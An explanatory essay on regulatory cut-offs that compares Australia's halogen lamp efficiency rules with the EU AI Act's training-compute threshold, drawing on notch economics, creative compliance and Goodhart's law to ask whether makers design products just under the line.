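# Halogen lamp phase-outs and AI thresholds: do regulatory cut-offs invite products built just under the line?

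## Regulatory cut-offs, halogen lamps and training compute: the background

A regulatory cut-off, or threshold, is a number at which the duties in a rule begin or end. In lighting, it may be a lamp's power in watts or the light it gives per watt. In artificial intelligence (AI), it may be the amount of computation used to train a model. Manufacturers and developers know these numbers in advance, so they may design products to stay just outside the rule. Whether they do, and when this defeats the rule's purpose, matters to anyone setting a cut-off.

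Since October 2025, for example, Australia's lamp rules have included a narrow exemption for decorative lamps of up to 10 watts. A company that sells a 15-watt decorative halogen lamp there could replace it with a light-emitting diode (LED), as the regulator wants, or keep selling halogen lamps by bringing out a 10-watt version.

The AI example comes from the European Union's AI Act, which covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, that can do a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the developer then has extra duties of testing, reporting and security. Training a language model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about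 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a little under two thirds of the threshold. The presumption does not apply to that model, although the Commission can still designate a model on other grounds. It is impossible to tell from the total alone whether the developer stopped there because of the law, because the money ran out, or because a bigger model would have been too slow to serve.

### Why regulators choose a number

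Regulators usually face too many products and sellers to judge each product on its merits. Australia's Department of the Environment and Energy, in its *Decision Regulation Impact Statement* (2017), counted 436 businesses that had each imported more than 200 LED lamps in a single year. Only about 180 were lighting suppliers, and the others included builders and electrical contractors. With a numerical limit, a laboratory can measure a lamp and compare the result with the rule, and an importer can do the same before placing an order.

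The European Commission could not draw up a precise list of the abilities that make an AI model general-purpose. It also wanted conditions that were "simple to check", since many companies have to work out whether the law applies to them. It settled on the amount of computation used in training and the kind of output a model can produce.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the case for that choice. A developer can estimate the computation before training, from the planned model size and amount of data, so duties such as protection against theft can apply during training. A company that rents out the chips can check the total without seeing the model's design or data. Computation also costs money, so a high threshold spares start-ups and university groups. Heim and Koessler estimate that computing for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10²⁵ operations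 and $70 million at 10²⁶. Those figures assume cheap chip rental and leave out staff and earlier experiments, which helps explain why the European Commission puts the cost of training a model at the 10²⁵ line in the tens of millions of euros.

Regulators can seldom count the thing they care about, so they use a proxy, a number that stands in for something harder to measure. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for instance, puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, because the number of users is a workable proxy for influence over society. Any proxy will catch some cases that don't pose the problem and miss some that do, and a maker may be able to change the number without changing the underlying problem.

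Heim and Koessler accept this for training compute and conclude that the cruder a proxy is, the lighter the duties attached to it should be. They think a compute limit should serve as a first filter that brings a model to the regulator's attention, and that closer tests should then determine which safeguards the model needs. A developer would also gain little by staying just under a limit that triggers only a notification.

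Fixed thresholds can also become outdated. The Australian department concluded that the country's minimum energy performance standards (MEPS), which set the efficiency a product must meet to be sold there, had fallen behind lamp technology and no longer removed the least efficient lamps from the market. A compute limit can become outdated in two ways at once. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation, so capable models can fall below the limit. Chips also get cheaper (Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of computation per dollar roughly every two years), which brings smaller developers above a limit that was meant to exempt them.

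### Four kinds of lamp

In an incandescent lamp, an electric current heats a thin tungsten wire, the filament, until it glows. Most of the energy leaves as heat. A halogen lamp works the same way but has a different gas around the filament. In a compact fluorescent lamp (CFL), an electric arc passes through mercury vapour and produces ultraviolet radiation, which a phosphor coating on the glass turns into visible light. An LED produces light in a semiconductor chip, often with a phosphor to adjust the colour.

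Engineers compare lamps by efficacy, the lumens of light produced per watt of power (lm/W). The table gives the Australian department's typical figures for a 700-lumen lamp, which is roughly as bright as an old 60-watt bulb. The last column is calculated by division.

| Lamp type | Typical efficacy (lm/W) | Power needed for 700 lumens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incandescent | about 11 | about 64 W |
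| Halogen, mains voltage | about 14 | 50 W |
| Compact fluorescent | 50–75 | 9–14 W |
| LED | 20–130 | 5–35 W |

The LED range is wide because the department drew on tests of good and bad products from several countries between 2014 and 2017. The average for ordinary LED lamps in its Australian database was 83 lm/W, or about 8 watts for the same light. Replacing an incandescent lamp with a halogen therefore saves about 14 watts, while replacing it with an average LED saves about 56. A phase-out that leaves halogen lamps in most sockets achieves about a quarter of the available saving.

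The halogen lamp's small advantage comes from a chemical cycle. Tungsten slowly evaporates from any hot filament, and in an ordinary bulb it settles on the glass and blackens it. In a halogen lamp, a little iodine or bromine combines with the evaporated tungsten. The compound drifts through the gas until it nears the filament, where the heat breaks it up and the tungsten settles back on the wire.

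Coaton and Fitzpatrick (1980), two engineers at the British company Thorn Lighting, described the halogen as purely a cleaning mechanism for the glass. The lamp's longer life and higher efficacy come from the smaller bulb that clean glass permits. According to the physicist Rüdiger Paschotta's *Halogen Lamps*, the glass has to reach around 250 °C for the halogen cycle to keep it clear, so makers put the filament in a small capsule, often of quartz. They can then run the filament at 2,900 to 3,200 kelvin without an unreasonably short life.

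Makers can also mount that capsule inside a full-sized glass bulb with a normal screw or bayonet cap. The result looks like an old light bulb and fits the same socket. An eco-halogen is a lamp of this kind, with a power draw roughly 30 per cent below that of the incandescent bulb it replaces. (Australia did not ban other halogens in 2021 in favour of eco-halogens, as a common account has it; the rule of October 2025 takes eco-halogens off the market too.)

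The Australian department describes mains-voltage halogens as 30 per cent more efficient than incandescent lamps. This is close to the 27 per cent gain from 11 to 14 lm/W, but that gain reduces the power needed for the same light by only 21 per cent. With Paschotta's value of about 16 lm/W for a 60-watt household halogen, the saving over an 11 lm/W incandescent lamp would be 31 per cent, though a 60-watt halogen is also brighter than the 700-lumen lamp in the table.

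These efficacies also show how a limit in watts differs from a limit in lumens per watt. At 14 lm/W, a 10-watt halogen gives 140 lumens. Five of them in a chandelier give 700 lumens and draw 50 watts, the same as the single halogen lamp in the table. A watt limit caps the power each lamp draws, which works as a proxy for low energy use only if people do not add lamps to make up for the dimness. A minimum efficacy avoids this problem because it limits the watts used per lumen, however many lamps supply the light.

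### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a computer performs to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. A chip's speed, by contrast, is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of the Nvidia A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At full speed, one A100 completes about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, so performing 10²⁵ in the same time would take about 53,000 of these chips.

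For many language models a rule of thumb gives the total without any record of the chips:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more. The rule holds for large "dense" models, which use all of their parameters on every token.

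For the model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the calculation is 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Before reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer could train a model of the same size on almost 24 trillion tokens, or a model with about 111 billion parameters on the same text.

The Commission also accepts a hardware-based estimate, calculated by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved in practice. For a newer Nvidia chip, the H100, the Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, half of it achieved. On those assumptions, the same training run would occupy 10,000 chips for about fifteen days.

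Either way the answer is approximate. The Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30 per cent, so a developer who reports anything above about 7.7 × 10²⁴ may actually have crossed the threshold.

Training compute is also different from model size, because it depends on the amount of training data too. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose above a lower cut-off of 10²³ FLOP, which it set by working through eight existing models that it did not name. One had 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP and put it below the cut-off. Another was less than a sixth of the size, at 600 million parameters, but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP and put it above.

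Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable because bigger models with more training data make smaller prediction errors, and models with smaller errors have tended to do better at practical tasks. The errors have shrunk with compute in regular patterns that researchers call scaling laws.

Greater capability can in turn raise risk, because a more capable model can do more damage in the wrong hands and more people will come to rely on it. Heim and Koessler stress that each link in this chain is loose, and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. A model that only transcribes speech may take a great deal of compute but pose little risk, while a smaller model trained in a hazardous field could be dangerous.

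Heim and Koessler nevertheless consider compute hard to game. A developer who wants a low score on a test of dangerous abilities might get one without making the model much weaker, but a developer who cuts compute and keeps the same methods gets a weaker model. This argument depends on the methods staying the same. Heim and Koessler grant that better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given ability, but they class this as natural progress, not circumvention. That distinction is fair as to motive, but it matters less to the regulator, because a dangerous model under the line is equally dangerous whether its developer was aiming for the line or had better algorithms.

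Improvements after the main training run add to the difficulty. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these can help as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute, while fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) usually took only about 1 per cent of the original compute when they wrote. Even a 5-fold gain would let the 70-billion-parameter model perform like one trained with about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of larger models can use the same techniques, so the ranking of models may not change much, but a fixed limit does not depend on rank.

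### Four responses to a cut-off

When a new cut-off threatens a product, its maker can respond as the regulator hoped. A lamp company can replace its halogen lamps with LEDs. An AI developer can train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, test it for dangerous abilities and fix any problems it finds.

A maker can also redesign the product to fall just within the limit. A lamp maker might replace a 15-watt halogen with a 10-watt one, and an AI developer might trim the training data until total training compute falls just below the threshold. If many makers do this, products cluster on the favourable side of the cut-off. Economists call this bunching, and they expect it most where the cost of compliance jumps at the cut-off (a notch). A product just inside the limit is by itself weak evidence of redesign in response to the rule, because some products would have been there without it.

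Stopping at the line is not always a failure. A lamp that barely clears a minimum efficacy still produces as many lumens per watt as the rule required. Problems arise when the threshold is only a loose proxy for the harm, because a maker can then meet it without reducing the harm. Legal scholars call this creative compliance, which means meeting the letter of a rule while frustrating its purpose.

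Relabelling changes a product's description, but not the product itself, so that it falls into an exempt class. A seller might market a general-use bulb as decorative. The AI Act exempts models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market, and a developer might be tempted to stretch that description. The Commission has partly guarded against this by looking at what a model can do. A speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP falls outside the general-purpose rules only if it can do little beyond such narrow work. Stricter numerical limits would not address relabelling, which calls for tighter definitions and inspectors to check that products meet them.

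A maker that lobbies tries to get the line moved, without changing the product or its label. Regulators also move lines for their own reasons, and the two can look alike from outside. In the spring of 2025 the Commission consulted the public on a draft that set the general-purpose cut-off at 10²² FLOP. The final text, published in July, raised it tenfold to 10²³, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions, *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission explained that the models below 10²³ among its original examples came from academic groups and other non-commercial researchers, and so did not represent the models that the Act should cover. This is not evidence of lobbying, but the change meant that a commercial language model with 5 × 10²² FLOP, which the draft would have treated as general-purpose, fell below the cut-off without being altered.

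## What economic and legal theory predicts near a cut-off

Much of the economic theory of cut-offs comes from taxation. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod 2013), a survey of sudden jumps in tax bills, describes an American tax credit for retirement saving. A married couple with an income of $30,000 could claim back half of the first $2,000 they saved, or $1,000. With one more dollar of income, they could claim back only 20 per cent, or $400. That extra dollar cost them $600, so a couple who expected to earn $30,300 would have been better off earning $300 less.

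A rule that starts at a given wattage or amount of computation can create the same kind of jump, or notch, for a manufacturer or developer.

### The decision to shrink

Suppose a developer would train a model with x* operations if there were no rule, because that size earns the most. A rule now applies to every model above a line T, and complying costs a fixed amount F, whatever the model's size. If x* is above T, the developer can train the model as planned and pay F, or shrink it to T and avoid F. It would not choose a size between T and x*, because it would earn less than at x* and still owe F.

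Shrinking also has a cost, because the smaller model earns less. A simple formula for that loss is

cost of shrinking = k(ln x* − ln T)²

where ln is the natural logarithm and k measures how much the developer's profit depends on size. Because of the logarithms, only the ratio of x* to T matters, so halving a large model costs as much as halving a small one. Because of the square, a small trim costs almost nothing and a deep cut costs a great deal. That is reasonable if x* really was the best size, since a model very slightly smaller than the best one should be nearly as profitable.

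The developer shrinks the model if the loss is less than F, which happens when

ln(x*/T) < √(F/k)

Suppose, for illustration, that F is $2 million and k is $50 million. Then √(F/k) is 0.2, and a logarithm of 0.2 corresponds to a ratio of about 1.22. Only developers whose plans are up to about 22 per cent above the line will shrink them.

| Planned size | Cost of shrinking to the line | Cost of complying | Cheaper choice |
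| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 × T | $0.45 million | $2 million | Shrink |
| 1.2 × T | $1.7 million | $2 million | Shrink |
| 1.5 × T | $8.2 million | $2 million | Comply |
| 2 × T | $24 million | $2 million | Comply |
| 10 × T | $265 million | $2 million | Comply |

So only some of the developers planning models above a cut-off have reason to scale down to it. Those planning models up to 22 per cent above the line would do so. They would make up about 9 per cent of developers if plans were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between T and ten times T. If the duties cost four times as much, the range would extend to 49 per cent above the line. The developer planning a model of ten times T would still build it and comply unless the duties cost more than $265 million.

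The result depends heavily on k, which could plausibly vary a lot. If developers had another way to make up for most of the lost size, k might be $0.5 million instead of $50 million. They would then shrink plans of up to 7.4 times the line to save the same $2 million.

### The empty range

In this model, every developer who planned to train a model between T and 1.22T moves down to T, so a chart of model sizes would show a pile at T and a gap just above it. The gap is useful evidence that the threshold caused the pile. Models might pile up at T for an unrelated reason, such as T being a round number or the size that fits a common cluster of chips, but such reasons don't usually empty the range above.

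A researcher can also work backwards from the gap to k. If the gap ends 22 per cent above the line and compliance costs $2 million, k is about $50 million. Kleven and Waseem's *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (2013) did something similar for income tax in Pakistan, comparing the surplus of taxpayers below a cut-off with the shortage above it. Part of the range above a tax notch should be empty, because anyone there could take home more by earning less, as the American couple could.

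In practice, some people do end up in that range. Slemrod attributes this to frictions, meaning anything that stops people adjusting, such as a job with fixed hours. AI developers face frictions too, because they fix much of a training run's design in advance and can't always predict the final compute total. The 30 per cent margin that the European Commission allows on compute estimates is wider than the whole gap in the example. A cautious developer would also aim some way below the line, so models would cluster less tightly beneath it. The lack of a clear gap in the data would therefore be weak evidence that nobody was avoiding the rule.

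### What changes if the duty is gradual

Now suppose compliance costs nothing at the line itself and rises by $2 million each time the model's size doubles. A small cut in size now saves some money, so the developer may choose a size between T and x*. It keeps cutting until a further small cut would lose as much as it saves. If k is $50 million, the total cut is about 3 per cent.

Developers whose plans are less than about 3 per cent above the line cut them back to the line. Those with larger plans cut them by 3 per cent and stay above it. A small cluster still forms at T, but no gap appears, and no developer makes a big change to avoid a small excess. Economists call this gradual kind of threshold a kink. Its drawback is that every developer above the line trims slightly, including those who would not have changed their plans under a notch.

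A regulator could also split the duties into stages. With four widely spaced lines, each adding $500,000 of duties, developers whose plans were up to about 10 per cent above a line would shrink them to avoid crossing it. If plans were spread evenly on the logarithmic scale, twice as many developers in total would stop at one of the four lines as would stop at a single line adding $2 million. But none would give up more than $500,000 to do so, and their combined losses from shrinking would be half as large.

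Lawyers debate the same choice, between what Fox and Goldin (2020) call sharp lines and sliding scales in *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law*. A sliding scale is sometimes practical. Slemrod points to Germany, where in 2010 the tax rate on each extra euro rose smoothly from 14 to 24 per cent between incomes of €8,004 and €13,469. Other duties are hard to grade. Many countries let small firms use a simplified form of value-added tax, and it's hard to imagine a continuous range of systems between that and the full version. An AI regulator could scale the depth of testing with the size of a model, but a developer either has to report a serious incident or doesn't.

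Slemrod concludes that notches are worse than smooth schedules unless they are cheaper to run or easier for people to notice and understand. Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod (2017), in *A characteristics approach to optimal taxation*, seem to conclude the opposite, that the best available tax system will generally contain notches. The case for smooth schedules assumes that the government can set any schedule it likes. Gillitzer and colleagues reach a different result because they assume that it can manage only a few tax rates and must sort a huge and changing range of goods among them, which is the position most product regulators are in.

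### Products that exist because of the line

Makers seldom avoid a tax just by shrinking a product, although manufacturers did make 17.9-inch arrows when the United States taxed shafts of 18 inches or longer. More often, they change the design. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, sellers soon offered a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered seats in the back. When Indonesia taxed motorcycles favourably, manufacturers built a three-wheeled one with long benches for up to eight passengers. Gillitzer and colleagues call this tax-driven product innovation.

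In their model, every product has two qualities that buyers care about, such as a car's carrying capacity and its style, and the tax depends on only one of them. A higher tax applies once that quality passes a set level. Buyers who wanted little of it buy the same products as before. Those who wanted somewhat more than the set level choose exactly that level, and those who wanted the most pay the higher tax. The buyers who choose the set level also change how much they buy of the untaxed quality.

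The product at the line therefore has a different mix of qualities from the one it replaced. An AI developer who stops at a training-compute limit might likewise spend more on better data or on extra computation when the model answers questions. Such substitutes make up for some of the lost performance, which lowers k in the notch model and widens the range of developers who shrink their training runs.

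Slemrod's practical rule, based on related work with Kleven, is that the government should, if it can, draw the line so close to the favoured product that no new product fits between them. A tax break meant for panel trucks would cover existing panel-truck designs but exclude versions with windows or rear seats. The same rule applies to exemptions from a product standard, though a tightly drawn line may also exclude a useful new product that nobody had thought of.

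### When avoiding a rule helps its purpose

Avoidance is wasteful, but it may also reduce the harm that the rule targets. In *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, Kaplow (2017) models a rule that exempts firms below a certain output. Regulated firms still do some harm, but less per unit than exempt ones. The most efficient firms stay large and comply, moderately efficient firms cluster just below the threshold, and the least efficient would be below it even without the rule.

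In another invented example, a regulated firm makes 100 units of output, each of which does 1 unit of harm. To escape the rule, it cuts output to 40 units, each of which now does 2 units of harm, so total harm falls from 100 to 80. If each unregulated unit did 3 units of harm, the total would rise to 120. Whether the firm's escape is bad for the public depends on how much it cuts output and how much more harm each remaining unit does.

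Kaplow shows that a rule can be worthwhile even when no firm ends up subject to it, because all the benefit comes from firms that cut output to stay exempt. The incentive to shrink can therefore be too weak as well as too strong. This assumes that harm rises in step with output. It also matters where the lost output goes. Kaplow warns that exemptions can shift harmful activity towards small firms, which may then cause far more than their share of the damage.

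Lamps fit this model fairly well. Replacing a 15-watt halogen with a 10-watt one cuts power use by a third if buyers don't add lamps to make up for the lost light. An average LED could match the original lamp's light with about 2.5 watts, so the redesign saves 5 watts out of a possible 12.5. That helps, but much less than the regulator hoped. An AI model trained with compute just below a limit is harder to judge, because nobody knows whether its risk falls in proportion to its training compute.

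### Rules, standards and bright lines

A regulator doesn't have to use a number. Legal scholars distinguish rules, such as "no decorative lamp above 10 watts", from standards, such as "no decorative lamp that uses more power than it reasonably needs". In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Kaplow distinguishes the two by when their requirements are decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or official decides what a standard requires afterwards.

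The choice between a rule and a standard depends mostly on who has to work out what the law requires, and how often. The regulator has to study lamps before writing a good rule, which is expensive, but importers can then check their lamps cheaply. Under a standard, the regulator avoids that work, but every importer has to guess what an official will later find reasonable, perhaps with a lawyer's help. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often and in much the same form, while standards suit rare or varied ones. People are also more likely to comply if they can find out in advance what the law requires.

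Kaplow separates this choice from the choice between simple and complex laws. A single wattage limit is a crude proxy because it is simple, and it would be just as crude if the regulator announced it after the sale. A detailed rule with a different limit for each lamp shape and use would fit the harm better, but it would also create more cut-offs and more products near them.

Bright lines also leave officials little room to favour a friend or punish a critic, and they limit disputes. Slemrod compares school marks out of 100, which give every student a reason to complain, with letter grades, which give a reason only to those near a boundary, although they complain harder. A developer whose model is at a hundredth of a compute limit needs no legal advice about the limit, but might need a good deal under a vague duty to train models safely.

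The main case against bright lines is that people can learn from them exactly what to build. In *Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law* (1999), the tax lawyer David Weisbach argues that this problem is unavoidable wherever the law treats similar things differently. He describes tax law as having clear cases at either end and a continuous range of transactions between them. Ordinary shares are plainly equity and a short-term senior loan is plainly debt, but financiers can design almost anything in between. Wherever the line goes, the transactions just on either side of it will be close substitutes, and some people will switch.

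Weisbach therefore sees little use in asking what debt or a corporation "really" is. He would put the line where the resulting changes in behaviour waste the least. His standard example is a 30 per cent tax on wheat when people can also buy barley. If everyone switches to barley, the government collects nothing, but people who preferred wheat are worse off.

The United States once had a line of that sort between corporations and partnerships. Officials applied a test of four factors, including whether the business had central management and an unlimited life. Partnerships paid less tax, so lawyers learned to draft a company's papers so that it qualified as a partnership. Companies paid heavily for this advice, and the government still lost the tax. In 1996 the Treasury moved the line, broadly speaking, to whether investors could trade the company's shares on a public market. This is also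 a bright line, but a much better one, because a business that needs public investors can't easily give them up to avoid tax.

The sharpness of a cut-off may therefore matter less than what it measures. A company will drop a word from its articles of association for a small tax saving, but it won't give up access to the stock market. In the notch model's terms, the Treasury chose a characteristic with a high k.

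### Creative compliance and anti-avoidance law

Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan gave an influential account of creative compliance in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991). They looked at tax avoidance and at off-balance-sheet finance, in which a company keeps debt out of its group's accounts by borrowing through a business it controls but that falls outside the legal definition of a subsidiary. This breaks no rule, but investors don't see the debt that the rule was meant to disclose. A creative complier can show the whole arrangement to the authorities, whereas someone who breaks the law in secret risks punishment.

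McBarnet and Whelan doubted that writing broad principles, and having courts interpret them by their purpose, would solve the problem. Businesses press for certainty, officials respond with guidance and rulings, and the guidance gradually becomes a new set of detailed rules. American employment tax seems to support their view. US tax officials use twenty factors, many of them hard to measure, to tell an employee from an independent contractor. Slemrod expects that as rulings make clear which combinations fall on which side of the line, people will bunch around that line too.

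Another remedy is to keep the bright line but back it with a standard. Many tax systems have a general anti-avoidance doctrine, which allows a court to disregard an arrangement that exists only for its tax result. In the United States, a transaction subject to the doctrine must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from the tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving tax.

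Such a doctrine works best against artificial arrangements. Slemrod repeats a story from Jerusalem, where the annual property tax on a flat jumped by 1,682 shekels at 120 square metres. Some people reportedly bought two smaller adjacent flats and knocked down the wall between them. A court could reasonably treat the result as one home. It could also treat a training run as one run if a developer split it in two and counted each half separately.

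If a developer really does train a smaller model, one that costs less and can do less, nothing about it is a sham. To apply the doctrine anyway, a court would have to decide what the developer would have built without the rule, and only the developer knows that. Anti-avoidance law can therefore deal with splitting and relabelling, but it does little about honest redesign. To cover redesigned products, a regulator needs a separate power to regulate them for the harm they can do, whatever the maker's motive.

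### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law concerns numbers rather than the people and lawyers involved in creative compliance. The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975, after statistical relationships between the money supply and interest rates had broken down in Britain. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. A popular version makes the broader claim that any measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

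The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is too strong. A minimum efficacy for lamps is a target and remains a good measure, because a lamp can't easily meet it without achieving the goal of using less electricity for the same light.

A proxy fails when developers can lower the measured number without lowering the risk as much. Suppose a regulator notices that models trained with more computation have been more dangerous. The computation itself may have made them so, but the companies that could afford it may also have had the best data and researchers, and some of the danger may have come from those. If so, a developer who trains a smaller model with the same data and staff will reduce computation by more than the risk. The models at the line will also differ from the ones the regulator studied, because some will now come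 from developers who wanted a bigger model and have worked hard to make up the difference.

Even if shrinking a model removes none of its danger, the notch model implies that with k at $50 million the rule misses only models planned at up to 22 per cent above the line. That leak would be tolerable, but a substitute that preserves a model's dangerous abilities will often preserve its commercial value too, which makes k low. With k at $0.5 million, models planned at seven times the line would escape with their dangers intact. A proxy is therefore most likely to fail badly when developers have a cheap substitute for what it counts.

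### Five questions for any cut-off

1. How large is the jump in duties? Only the extra cost counts, so a developer who would have tested the model anyway has less reason to avoid a testing rule. Makers also respond to the cost they expect, which may not be the true one. Slemrod found that at least half of the undergraduates starting a public finance course mistook ordinary income-tax brackets for notches.

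2. How cheaply can the measured number fall without the harm falling? An engineer may be better placed to answer this than a lawyer. If the number can fall only when the harm falls too, bunching at the line is a sign that the rule is working.

3. How much harm lies below the line? A rule for large factories won't clean a river if small workshops cause most of the pollution. In that case the line is in the wrong place, even if no factory ever shrinks to avoid it.

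4. Can the exempt type replace the regulated one? In the 1990s American bankers devised a security that counted as debt for tax and as preferred stock for almost everything else. According to Weisbach, it effectively replaced preferred stock in the market. An exemption for a product with few other uses carries much less risk.

5. How fast can the rule be amended? In 1969 Congress gave the US Treasury the power to define debt, and the Treasury took eleven years to propose regulations. Bankers quickly designed a security that passed as debt under the new text, although no court would have accepted it before, and the Treasury withdrew the regulations before they took effect. Delay matters even more when technology moves the line by itself. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year (an invented rate), a two-year amendment process would let through models as capable as those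 that once took four times the limit, far beyond the 22 per cent that developers in the worked example could gain by shrinking.

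## The Australian record: from the 2009 phase-out to the 10-watt exemption

Australia has phased out inefficient light bulbs twice. In 2009 it began to remove ordinary incandescent lamps but kept halogens on sale, because regulators had set the minimum efficiency at a level a typical halogen could just meet. In October 2025 it raised the minimum far above what any hot filament can reach, with a small exemption for decorative lamps under 10 watts. Manufacturers had little need to redesign halogens for the first rule and would gain little by designing lamps to fit the second rule's exemption.

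### Two phase-outs and no ban in 2021

Malcolm Turnbull, then the environment minister, announced the first phase-out in February 2007. At the lighting industry's request, the government banned imports of ordinary pear-shaped incandescent bulbs in February 2009, nine months before a minimum energy performance standard applied to them in shops. The Department of the Environment and Energy later reported only a small number of illegal imports.

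Other lamps followed in stages, on a timetable set out in the Energy Labelling and MEPS Program's *Incandescent Lamp Efficacy* (2012), a ruling on behalf of the country's energy regulators. Candle-shaped, round and other decorative incandescents had to comply from October 2010 if they drew more than 40 watts, and from October 2012 if they drew more than 25. Mains-voltage halogens came under the standard in January 2011, with easier requirements. The regulators also provisionally scheduled mains-voltage spotlights for October 2013, but spotlights had no efficiency floor for another twelve years.

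In April 2018 officials recommended that energy ministers remove mains halogens as well. The ministers agreed to follow the European Union's forthcoming lamp rules, which at the time meant a start in September 2020. *Market Update and Conclusions for Minimum Energy Performance Standards for Lighting Products* (2024), written by the consultancy Beletich Associates for the Department of Climate Change, Energy, the Environment and Water, reports that the EU then postponed its own start to 2021 and that Covid-19 added to the delay in both the EU and Australia. Australian ministers did not approve the final rule until 19 July 2024, and it took effect on 4 October 2025.

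No 2021 ban took effect, although the delayed date may be the source of the common claim that one did. The official register shows the Australian Government's *Greenhouse and Energy Minimum Standards (Incandescent Lamps for General Lighting Services) Determination* (2016) in force until 3 October 2025, and it let suppliers sell any mains halogen that met the minimum standard.

Eco-halogens were among the lamps phased out in 2025. A 2024 Australian Government determination cancelled 13 registrations, eight held by Osram, four by Philips and one by Brilliant Lighting. They included Osram's Classic A ECO bulbs in 46, 57 and 77 watts, and Philips's 28-watt ClassicHalo candles and round lamps.

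Shoppers may still come across halogens. According to Energy Rating's *Changes to the registration requirements for lamps* (2025), a notice on the government's appliance-efficiency website, suppliers have until 3 October 2030 to sell stock that was in the country before 3 October 2025, if it meets conditions in the Act. LED lamps have had their own minimum standards since March 2026.

### An efficiency floor that halogens could pass

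The first phase-out set a minimum efficacy, in lumens per watt, that rose with the lamp's brightness:

minimum efficacy = 2.8 ln L − 4.0

where L is the light output in lumens. For a 700-lumen lamp this comes to 14.3 lm/W. A typical incandescent lamp manages about 11 and fails by a wide margin. A typical mains halogen manages about 14, so it fails too, but only just.

In 2010 the regulators reviewed the market and found that too few mains halogens would meet the floor. They lowered it for those lamps by 5 per cent, to a level similar to Europe's, which allowed a typical halogen to pass. The table shows the effect on a 700-lumen lamp and the floor that replaced the reduced floor in 2025.

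| Floor for mains halogens | Minimum efficacy at 700 lumens | Most power allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard formula | 14.3 lm/W | 49 W |
| Standard formula less 5 per cent | 13.6 lm/W | 51 W |
| Since October 2025 | 51.6 lm/W | 14 W |
| *Typical mains halogen, for comparison* | *about 14 lm/W* | *50 W (actual draw)* |

The regulators meant the concession to last until September 2012, but they extended it by a year after the industry told them that halogens had not improved enough to meet the full standard. The Australian Government's 2012 determination kept the September 2013 end date, but its 2016 determination applied the lower floor with no end date.

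The documents show that the regulators lowered the legal minimum to fit halogens already on the market, after makers persuaded them that these lamps could not meet the original one. The makers therefore didn't have to redesign anything. Someone with only test data would see halogens just above the minimum and might well mistake this for bunching.

The concession was defensible when the regulators made it. LEDs made up only 2 per cent of the lamps in Australian homes in 2010, and without halogens many buyers would have had to choose a CFL. The concession was harder to justify once good LEDs were on sale, and by then it no longer had an end date.

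Around 2018 the regulator's check tests found halogen models that fell short of the minimum standards, and suppliers withdrew a significant number. A typical lamp cleared the efficacy floor by less than 3 per cent, so a small manufacturing shortfall would have made it fail. Some models may have failed for other reasons, though, since halogens also had to last 2,000 hours and keep at least 80 per cent of their brightness for three quarters of their rated life.

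### What households bought

Researchers counted the lamps in samples of Australian homes in 2010 and again in 2016, when they visited 180.

| Lamp type | Share of lamps, 2010 | Share of lamps, 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incandescent | 23% | 13% |
| Halogen, mains voltage | 9% | 17% |
| Halogen, low voltage | 26% | 15% |
| CFL and fluorescent tube | 40% | 40% |
| LED | 2% | 15% |

The incandescent share fell by ten percentage points, while the share of mains-voltage halogens rose by eight. The Department of the Environment and Energy concluded that halogens had mostly replaced incandescents. LEDs spread quickly, but mainly as downlights replacing low-voltage halogens, and LEDs for general lighting were only 3 per cent of all lamps in 2016. In the sockets the 2009 rule mainly targeted, the usual replacement was therefore a lamp that uses only about a fifth less power for the same light.

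The first audit came a year after the import ban and three years after the announcement, so the change in these counts leaves out any household's earlier switch from incandescents to CFLs.

Halogens and incandescents together made up 66 per cent of the lamps that supermarkets sold in early 2017, against 18 per cent for LEDs. In the 2016 audit, halogens and incandescents filled 45 per cent of sockets and used more than 60 per cent of the lighting energy. Much of the difference between their shares of sales and sockets comes from how long the lamps last. On the department's figures, a halogen runs for 2,000 hours and an LED for 15,000, so a socket goes through seven or eight halogens in the life of one LED.

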